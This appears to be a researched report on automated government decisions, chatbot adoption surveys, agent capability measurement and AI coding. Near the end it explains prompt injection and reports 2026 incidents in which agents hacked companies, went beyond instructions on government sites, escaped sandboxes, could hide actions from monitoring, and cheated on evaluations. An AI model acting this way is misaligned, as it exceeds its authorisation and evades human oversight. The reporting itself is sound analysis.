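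Stopping it took far longer. The government had already counted the savings in its budget, and admitting that the debts were unlawful would mean refunding them. Each month of recoveries added to the possible refunds, which probably made officials even less willing to stop. Claimants saw only their own letters and could easily assume they had made a mistake.

It also matters who has the power to stop a system. California's motor vehicle regulator could ban Waymo from freeways because the regulator did not run the cars or depend on their revenue. In Australia, the department that ran Robodebt stood to lose if the program ended, and an official misled the Ombudsman who was meant to check it.

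Robodebt fell far short of dominating everyday life, since it reached less than 2% of Australians and concerned only one part of their dealings with the state. But for the people it reached, the government delegated much of the decision-making to software, and refusing was almost impossible. The strong reading still doesn't apply, because the country could end the scheme, and eventually did.

### Legal limits on automated decisions

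Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. The second exception gives governments considerable freedom, because a parliament can pass a law permitting an automated decision.

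Much depends on the word "solely". If an official clicks "approve" on every recommendation, the agency could claim that a human made the decision. European courts have made that argument harder to use:

- In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides.
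- In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered Uber's decisions to remove drivers for suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.
- In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people can demand a meaningful explanation of how a system used their data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the Dutch risk score might count as a decision if officials relied on it heavily when they stopped payments, but the case would be weaker if they used it only to choose which files to read. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that allows fully automated decisions in more cases, as long as people can contest them and ask for human intervention.

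The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or must repay them. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. Agencies must assign the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Those people must also be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

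These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027 for systems such as benefit checks, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind, including software like this.

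### When human review is a formality

Rules that require a human reviewer help only if the reviewer can and does disagree with the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Some of the results they left unchanged may have been right, but such a low figure suggests that staff seldom questioned the program. Poland abandoned the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against part of it.

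Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a bad system look safe. He proposes that before agencies introduce an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show that any oversight works.

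Other research is more encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those scores even though they didn't know about the fault. They could see other information about the family, which probably helped them notice that something was wrong. The Dutch officials, by contrast, had no explanation of the scores they received.

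Reviewers also need enough time to check each decision. If checking one Robodebt notice properly had taken an hour, 20,000 notices a week would have required about 570 full-time reviewers working 35 hours each. An agency that automates to save money has a strong reason to hire fewer reviewers and give them less time. Having a person review a decision doesn't guarantee an independent judgement, just as it doesn't when radiologists check AI readings.

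### How much AI governments use

Official counts suggest that government use of AI is widespread but often limited to trials or internal work. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit found 433 AI systems across 70 central government organisations in 2024. The Dutch government had resigned less than four years earlier over a scandal involving a risk model, yet the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register.

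In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes. By January 2025, the government's public register of algorithmic tools had 33 entries.

Growth has been faster in the United States. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that AI uses at 11 federal agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. All these counts predate 2026, so current totals are probably higher.

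The number of systems is also a poor measure of their effect on the public. A tool that summarises meetings for one office counts as one use, and so does a model that screens every benefit application in the country. Robodebt made unlawful claims against 433,000 people, but a count of AI systems would not have included it.

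## Chat assistants in daily life since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years about half of American adults were using chat assistants, general AI services that answer in conversation. People usually choose to use these assistants, whereas those who received Robodebt notices had no choice about the software that assessed them. Most of the conditions that helped feeds spread also apply to assistants.

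### How many people use them

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. About a quarter (24%) used one at least daily, including 4% who used one "almost constantly".

Pew worded its question slightly differently in the two surveys, asking in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the real rise was probably a little more than 16 points.

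Older adults are much less likely to use chatbots. In 2026, 66% of adults under 30 used them, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. Adults under 30 are no longer the most likely to use chatbots daily. Pew Research Center found that 31% of them do, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 49.

ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users worldwide in January 2025 to nearly 800 million that August, according to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI thought growth might have slowed slightly after that. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* equates the 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 to roughly a tenth of the world's adults.

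Much of the recent growth came from outside the richest countries, where 30% of internet users already used ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025. In India, the number of daily users grew sevenfold in a year, and India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. But India has about four times as many people, so a smaller share of its population used ChatGPT.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Two-thirds said they used AI regularly. That is higher than most American figures for chatbots, partly because the question covered AI of every kind. Online surveys also tend to miss the poorest people in poor countries, who are the least likely to use AI.

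### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of daily use in the United States differ by a factor of three. Verasight's *The Age of AI* (2025) and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) give figures for 2025. Ipsos (2026) ran a poll for Epoch AI in March 2026, just after Pew's poll.

| Survey | Date | What it counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | August 2025 | An AI tool every day | 25% |
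| NORC | November 2025 | AI every day for personal activities | 21% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | February 2026 | A chatbot about once a day or more | 24% |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | March 2026 | An AI service on six or seven days of the past week | 8% |

Half of adults had used an AI service in the past week, and 16% of those users, or 8% of all adults, had done so on six or seven days.

Sampling can't explain much of the gap between 8% and 24%. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, and Pew also recruits its panel randomly. The two surveys agreed closely on how many people use AI at all, although Pew asked about any chatbot use and Ipsos asked about use in the past week.

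The wording of the questions matters more. Pew asked people how often they use a chatbot, while Ipsos asked them to count the days they used AI. An office worker who uses ChatGPT from Monday to Friday would probably tell Pew "about once a day", but Ipsos would put the same person in the group that used AI on two to five days, about a quarter of all adults. This would explain the whole gap only if roughly two-thirds of that group considered themselves daily users. That seems too many, so people probably also exaggerate a little when they describe a habit instead of counting days.

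Another figure attributed to Epoch AI and Ipsos puts use on six or more days a week at 19% in August 2026, which would mean near-daily use had more than doubled in five months. This is weak evidence of a surge. Ipsos's poll published that August was taken in July and covered only employed adults, who probably use AI more than retired people do. If the 19% comes from that poll, some of the rise reflects a change in who answered. If it is a share of AI users rather than of all workers, the matching figure for March is 16%, and use hardly rose.

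The next poll doesn't settle this, because Epoch AI changed the questions in October 2026, when it started a monthly tracker. The top answer is now "5 or more days" instead of six or seven, so people who use assistants only from Monday to Friday now count in the top group. Near-daily use could therefore appear to jump between March and October even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Epoch AI warns that the new wording may affect the answers. Later waves of the tracker should be comparable with October's.

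Changing the sample can have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's poll from late 2025, about 57% of respondents had used AI in the past week, seven points more than in its March 2026 poll. Use is unlikely to have fallen over the winter. The earlier poll, run with a different company, represented registered voters, while the later one represented all adults.

Surveys also differ in what they treat as AI. Nearly half of the Gemini users in the March poll had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results, and some may never have opened the assistant itself. Pew asked about these summaries separately and found that 60% of adults read them. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 36% said they interact with AI of any kind several times a day or more. Only 16% used chatbots that often. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, 28% already gave the same answer about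 AI in general, so most of them must have been thinking of something other than ChatGPT.

Some surveys measure AI use by household rather than by individual. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 Census Bureau survey in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. That figure can include adults who do not use AI themselves but live with someone who does.

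The sponsor may also affect the results. SSRS's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52% of adults to 65% by May 2026. Edison Research and SSRS run the survey together using a randomly recruited panel, so the sample has no obvious flaw. But the companies sell this data by subscription and benefit when a striking number gets attention. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures for the same month imply weekly use of about 55%.

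Together, the surveys suggest that between half and two-thirds of American adults used AI weekly by mid-2026, and between a tenth and a quarter used it nearly every day. AI still reached well under nine in ten adults.

### How much time assistants take up

Most people who use assistants use them briefly. In the March poll, Ipsos asked users about the day in the past week when they had used AI most. Even on that day, 62% had done only one or two quick tasks, and just 6%, or about 3% of all adults, had relied on it heavily.

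In November 2025, ChatGPT users spent an average of 17 minutes a day in the app, according to Epoch AI, only about 6% more than in March. Those 17 minutes are less than 2% of a sixteen-hour waking day and a third of the time Britons spend watching YouTube. Gemini users spent 11 minutes, more than twice as long as in March. Assistants take up much less of people's time than phones and social media feeds. But time in an app can understate an assistant's influence, since a one-minute answer about a mortgage may matter more than an hour of videos.

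For paid work, the best data come from the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Workers who used generative AI in the previous week report how many days they used it and for how long on those days. To estimate the share of work hours spent using it, the economists add up this time and divide it by the total hours of all workers, including those who did not use AI.

Time saved is harder to measure. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Respondents choose a range, from less than one hour to more than four, and non-users count as having saved no time.

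The FRED Blog reports that workers saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, when AI assisted 6.3%. Take 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total:

- About 39 of them used AI for work that week.
- AI assisted 252 of the 4,000 hours, or about six and a half hours for each user.
- Users saved 88 hours, or about two and a quarter hours each.
- Across all 100 workers, the saving comes to about 53 minutes each.

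An hour of work with AI therefore saved about 21 minutes. In late 2024, people used AI for 4.1% of work hours and saved 1.6%, or about 23 minutes per hour of use. The total saving grew because people used AI for more of their work. The reported saving per hour of use stayed about the same, even though the models had improved a great deal. Either figure could be off by several minutes because the survey asks about time saved in broad ranges.

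People may also be poor judges of the time they save. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), from the research organisation METR, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's office workers, because the tools are now out of date and the developers knew their software unusually well. The misjudgement is more worrying for the survey, which has no measured times to check its answers against.

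Workers' estimates also leave out any extra work for other people. If an employee saves half an hour by sending an unchecked AI-written report and a colleague spends an hour correcting it, the survey records only the half hour saved.

Gallup's surveys show the same gap between trying AI and using it often. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but only 15% used it daily. Daily use had been 13% in February, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Other pollsters get different results here too. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) had already put daily use at work at 22% in August 2025.

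In the March poll, half of the people who used AI for work relied on a personal subscription or a free service, and a third used one their employer provided. Many employees did not have to wait for their firms to provide AI, which helps explain why its reach grew so quickly. Among employed AI users, 20% said AI now did parts of their job that they used to do themselves, and 74% said it did not.

The share of work hours spent using AI is therefore only about an eighth of the 50% threshold, and Harvard's lower figure for August suggests that the share may not be rising steadily.

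### What people ask for

Pew asked about nine uses:

| Use | Share of US adults | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 86% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 38% | 63% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 40% |
| News | 13% | 27% |
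| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| Companionship | 4% | 8% |

These figures measure only reach, not how often people use a chatbot for each purpose.

By mid-2025, over 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer accounts were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to United Nations University. Users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 25 a week for each weekly user. About one message in ten involved tutoring.

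The kinds of requests people make roughly indicate how much they delegate. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) separates "asking" for information from "doing", where a person wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. In mid-2025, 56% of work messages were "doing" requests. Most of this is still limited delegation, because a person who asks for a draft email can read it before sending it. Only 9% of the AI users in the March poll had ever used a system that completed tasks on its own.

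One in five American adults now gets some medical advice from a chatbot, but a good model does not guarantee that they benefit. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a comparison group that used their usual sources. The people using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply.

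The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, the results suggest that exam scores are not a reliable measure of a medical chatbot's value.

Young adults are the most likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support. One in five adults under 30 has done so, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49. Fewer people use chatbots for companionship. Pew put the share at 4% of adults, and in the Ipsos poll 5% of adults, or 10% of AI users, had ever used AI for friendship or companionship. The real share could be higher, since some people may be too embarrassed to admit it.

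For this minority, giving up an assistant may be much harder than going back to a paper shopping list. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about losing a familiar personality, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. The complaints show that some users had become attached to the model, but they don't measure how many.

Fang and colleagues (2025) studied emotional attachment to chatbots in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week experiment with 981 people. At the end, participants who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but let people decide how long to talk, so heavy use may have made some participants lonelier, or lonely people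 may have used the chatbot more.

### Does distrust hold people back?

Americans are using AI more but remain suspicious of it. In Pew's survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Forty per cent expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to do good. Seventy-one per cent thought it would make their personal information less secure.

The groups with the most distrust of this kind are not always the ones that use chatbots least. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%. Women are almost twice as likely to expect AI to harm them personally as to benefit them, yet an 11-point gap between men's and women's use in 2024 had almost closed by 2026. Women are still less likely than men to use chatbots daily, at 20% against 27%. Distrust may explain some of that difference,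 but so may the kinds of jobs that men and women do.

Asian Americans fit the expected pattern better. Seven in ten use chatbots, and they are the only racial or ethnic group in the survey in which more people expect AI to benefit them than to harm them. Even so, their optimism may lead them to use chatbots, or finding chatbots useful may make them more optimistic.

People can fear a technology's effect on society and still use it without contradiction. Someone who thinks cars have ruined cities may drive to work, because staying home would not remove the traffic. Similarly, a student who expects AI to destroy jobs gains nothing by refusing its help with an essay, especially if classmates are using it.

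More specific doubts seem to keep some people away. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 54% of non-users said worry about personal information was a major reason, and 45% said the same about doubts over accuracy. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%, and 29% cited not knowing how to use chatbots. People could name several reasons, so the survey doesn't show how many would start if chatbots became more private or more accurate.

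Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. If only those who said they were at least somewhat likely to start did so, use would rise from 49% of adults to about 60%. People often predict their own habits badly, and few would have predicted in 2022 that they would soon ask a chatbot for medical advice. Still, the answers suggest that the remaining non-users will be harder to persuade than the first half of the population was.

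Distrust could also make people reluctant to hand decisions over to AI, even if they still use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) reported evidence of this from experiments in which people forecast students' test scores. Many participants refused to rely on an imperfect algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts exactly, but participants were much more willing when they could adjust the forecasts, even by only a few points. Users of a chat assistant have this kind of control because they can edit or ignore its answers, but they would lose it with a system that orders groceries without asking.

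People don't always check an AI's answers, even when they can. In the 47-country survey, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI, but two-thirds of employees who used it at work admitted they had relied on its output without checking it.

A shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, suggests why. People researched products with either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on a language model. Those using the language model finished faster and chose about as accurately as the search engine users when its information was right, but they tended to believe it when it was wrong and chose badly. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured the parts of each answer that were more likely to be wrong, and people caught many more of the errors.

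Distrust therefore seems to have little effect on whether people use assistants, except for a minority with specific worries about privacy or accuracy. It is more likely to limit delegation when people have to give up the final say openly than when they keep it but accept a plausible answer because checking it would take longer than asking the question did.

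## AI agents and how much people let them do

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. It can use them to act for the user, who would have to carry out a chat assistant's advice themselves. The model keeps choosing the next step until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. The same model often powers both agents and chat assistants, so the main difference is what the user allows it to do.

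### Rebooking a cancelled trip

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's flight the evening before a wedding. Sorting this out takes about ten steps: reading the cancellation notice, checking when the traveller must arrive, searching for other flights, comparing them, reading the fare rules, choosing a flight, accepting it in place of a refund, paying any extra, moving the hotel booking, and telling whoever is meeting the traveller at the airport.

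A chat assistant can help with the first six steps, and a bad suggestion does little harm because the traveller can ignore it. Approval starts to matter at the seventh step. In the United States, a passenger whose airline cancels a flight has a right to a refund, but generally loses it by accepting another flight. An agent could ask the traveller before accepting a flight, or accept one by itself. Payment comes next, and the bank needs some reason to believe that the traveller agreed to it. If the new flight lands after the ceremony, the traveller, the airline and the agent's developer could each blame one of the others.

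An agent that arranges a flight but leaves the final approval to the traveller still saves them nearly all the work. People therefore gain little by giving up that approval for a single errand. They gain much more when an agent produces hundreds of things to approve, as it can in software development.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, which also ran the experiment on programmers' speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent would be expected to complete half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task and doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs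 each agent about six times on every task and fits a curve of this general form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours less than three months later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low.

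The 12-hour figure is usable but rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's expanded test would take a person eight hours or more, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable (METR, 2026).

Cheating has made newer models even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the cheating attempts were left out. METR considers none of these figures robust. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

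### The gap between 50% and 80%

Few people would use a travel agent who succeeded half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two values give b ≈ 0.81, so the same curve can be extended to higher reliability:

| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5, in human time |
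|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models can do much longer tasks. Still, the table shows how a model can have a long horizon and remain unreliable at short tasks.

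An errand with many steps has a similar problem. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the errand, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. For the ten-step rebooking:

- At 95% per step, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.
- At 99% per step, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.
- To complete the whole errand 99% of the time, the agent needs about 99.9% per step.

This calculation underestimates the success rate if the agent can notice and fix its mistakes. An agent that gets 5% of steps wrong but repairs half of those errors would complete the errand about 78% of the time. It also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that can't use one airline's website may fail there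 every time but have no trouble with another airline's. If a company knew which errands its agent could handle, it could offer only those.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and results that software can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on such tests therefore greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real jobs.

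OpenAI's own data give some support to Naam's claim about the gap, but less to any claim that progress has been slow. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Those rates are well below what a 12-hour horizon would suggest. But the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in about seven months, though OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

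### How much code AI writes

Software developers have delegated more to agents than almost any other group. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024 and well over 30% in April 2025, so the current figure is probably higher. Both companies sell AI coding tools and reported these figures themselves.

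An independent estimate is lower but older. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated code and applied it to more than 30 million code changes on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the Python programming language in the United States, and that it had raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%.

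The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much people have delegated, because a developer may specify exactly what the code should do and read every line before using it. Two studies from 2026 examined who checked the code and whether more of it reached users.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity meant the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the product.

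*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Developers gained about 12% when they started and more as they kept using it. Two other methods gave average gains of 14 to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that those methods understate an effect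 that grows over time.

The extra pull requests were larger than before and included more new features, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. The gain was 44% in projects begun in 2022 or later, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, and monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The researchers regard the company as close to a best case.

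Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and automated reviewers checked 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

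Almost a third of code changes went through without human review, up from 11%. This is a clear case of a company letting AI do more without supervision, largely because people could not keep up. By April 2026, quality had not obviously dropped. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written code did not seem to need more fixes soon after it was merged. But these measures are crude, and would miss a security flaw that nobody had found yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

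### More code but few more finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They then estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

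The first generation of AI coding tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside developers brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Most of the gain therefore came from tools that developers supervise closely, although the agents that work alone were the newest.

The effect on finished software was much smaller. All three generations together increased the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and the number of releases, or published versions of software, by 30%. In the four app marketplaces the economists examined, new apps had become more common overall, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them.

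Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which human work limits what extra code can achieve. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor replacement for the human effort at the next stage. In a simplified version with equal weights, output is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it. If both start at 1, Y is 1. Tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises Y to only about 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to just 1.26.

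The equal weights are only an illustration, and the limit would move if AI took over the human stages too. The company in the first study had started doing this by automating its reviews. But more reviewing can't make people want more apps. The economists could not tell whether the new apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

### Agents outside software

More large companies are expanding their use of agents. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. A firm can count as scaling agents even if it uses them in only one department, so the survey doesn't show how much work firms let agents do.

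Most businesses are much smaller. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited Census Bureau data showing that the share of US firms using AI of any kind had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Only some of those firms would have used agents.

In a July 2026 Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. Of the ten tasks listed, data analysis was the most common, at 7.1%, followed by reading work documents, at 5.7%. Respondents could still have been checking every result, so the survey doesn't show that the AI worked unsupervised.

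Few people had used agents for themselves by the spring. In the March Ipsos poll, 9% of AI users said they had tried one, which is between 4 and 5% of all adults. Some people may not have recognised the term, and the share has probably grown since.

Purchases are an even stricter test, and public data on them are scarce. In December 2025, Visa announced that it and its partners had completed hundreds of agent-initiated transactions in early trials. Visa's network handles more than 200 billion payments a year. The announcement is now a year old. Many more shoppers reach a shop's website from a chatbot, but they usually choose and pay for the goods themselves.

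OpenAI tried to shorten this process in September 2025, when it let Americans buy from some Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. The buyer still had to confirm each order. In March 2026 the company moved away from the feature and let merchants use their own checkouts. This was only one product, but it suggests that connecting a model to shops is harder than getting it to recommend products.

### Security, payment and liability

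In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page with text telling it to send the user's passport details to a stranger. A language model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and it can't reliably tell which text to obey. OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers were unlikely ever to solve this problem completely. They can limit the damage by giving an agent access to fewer accounts or requiring approval before it sends anything, but both measures make the agent less useful.

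Payment rules usually assume that a person is present. For most online payments in the European Union, banks must ask for two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. An agent cannot provide a fingerprint, so the traveller generally has to approve the payment or set up an exception beforehand. Visa and Mastercard have been developing payment credentials for agents that can carry a spending limit. A limit could prevent an agent from paying $5,000 for a flight, but not from booking one on the wrong day.

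Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for customers. A shop that earns money from advertising has a reason to prefer human visitors, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product skips the adverts.

The law on mistakes is clearer when a business runs the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It is less clear who pays when a traveller's own agent makes a mistake when buying a ticket, because the airline sold a valid ticket and the traveller gave the agent permission to buy one.

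### Agents that left their test environments

Several incidents in 2026 made the question of how to control AI agents more urgent. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports milder incidents, in which OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer went beyond their instructions. Some found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any private information.

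OpenAI halted some training after the Hugging Face attack and again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

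The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

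Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. But by November, OpenAI's researchers were describing their work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

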